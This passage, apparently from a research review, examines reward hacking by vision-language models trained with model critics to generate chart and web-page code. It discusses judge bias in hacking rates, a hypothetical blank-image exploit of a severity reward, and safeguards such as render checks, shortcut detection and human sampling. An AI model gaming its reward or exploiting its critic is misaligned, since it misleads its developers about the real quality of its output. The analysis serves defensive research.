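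A bigger problem is that Qwen3-VL-235B supplied part of the training reward in the chart test and, according to the paper, also judged hacking, though with different instructions. If it accepted a certain kind of false claim about a chart, training would have encouraged such claims, and it might then have failed to count them as hacking. The lower rate could therefore mean that the generator hacked less or that its hacking had become harder for this judge to detect. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may reflect the judge's biases, and they did no large-scale human check.

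The hacking rate also counts bad answers without checking whether the model gave similar ones before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues address this with a second measure, the hacking rate among answers that earned a higher reward than the earlier model's answer to the same question. In several runs, this rate was higher than the overall rate, so gains in reward went disproportionately to bad answers. But the measure still doesn't check whether the earlier answer was also bad. Counting the cases where a good answer became bad would be more direct.

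### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a low or zero reward for code that doesn't render, which all the methods for code use in some form. This keeps the generator from being rewarded for code that only looks plausible. A program that draws almost nothing would still pass this check, and it could even score well under the severity reward. If Visual-ERM described a blank picture with a single error of severity 3, the reward would be 1.75 when M is 12, higher than the 1.5 for the chart with three real but smaller mistakes. Liu and colleagues don't report any such case, and the critic might well list every missing element separately. Still, a rule that gives blank pictures zero reward would be easy to add.

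Developers can also check for known shortcuts, such as pinning a web page's elements in place. Yang and colleagues found that the share of elements pinned this way fell slightly during reinforcement learning, from 0.7 to 0.5 percent. This is good evidence that their generator didn't use this shortcut, but such checks work only for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

GRPO usually penalizes the generator for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. This limits how far the generator can follow a bad reward, but it also slows learning from a good one. Liu and colleagues use such a penalty, Chen and colleagues set its weight to zero, and Yang and colleagues leave it out. The penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking, which occurred in the runs by Yao and colleagues even though they included it.

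Changing the training algorithm or the generator's size may reduce hacking without eliminating it. Yao and colleagues tested three algorithms with an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence. With GRPO, 48 to 53 percent of the answers counted as hacking, depending on the model's size, compared with 67 to 68 percent for RLOO, a similar method. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2 percent for the smallest model to 45.5 percent for one with 8 billion parameters. With the basic reward for safety questions, a model with 32 billion parameters hacked less than half as often as one with 2 billion, but its rate was still 11.9 percent.

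Using a different model for the final test makes it harder for the generator to score well just by learning what its critic rewards. Li and colleagues trained with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yang and colleagues separated the two roles less when they tested revised pages, because Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluated the pages and had also labeled the comparisons used to train the judge that guided the generator's training. Even models from different companies can share a weakness, as the tests with edited photographs showed.

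People can find errors that all the models miss. Yang and colleagues had people rate 69 edited web pages, and the average rose from 4.60 out of 5 before reinforcement learning to 4.87 afterward. This is evidence of a real improvement, though only for edits made on request. During training, developers could repeatedly have people mark the errors in a small sample of outputs without seeing the rewards. If the reward keeps rising while the number of errors stays the same, the generator is probably exploiting the critic.

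A small random sample can miss a rare exploit. If 1 percent of outputs contain one, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. Adding some of the highest-scoring outputs to the sample should help, since successful exploits are probably more common among them.
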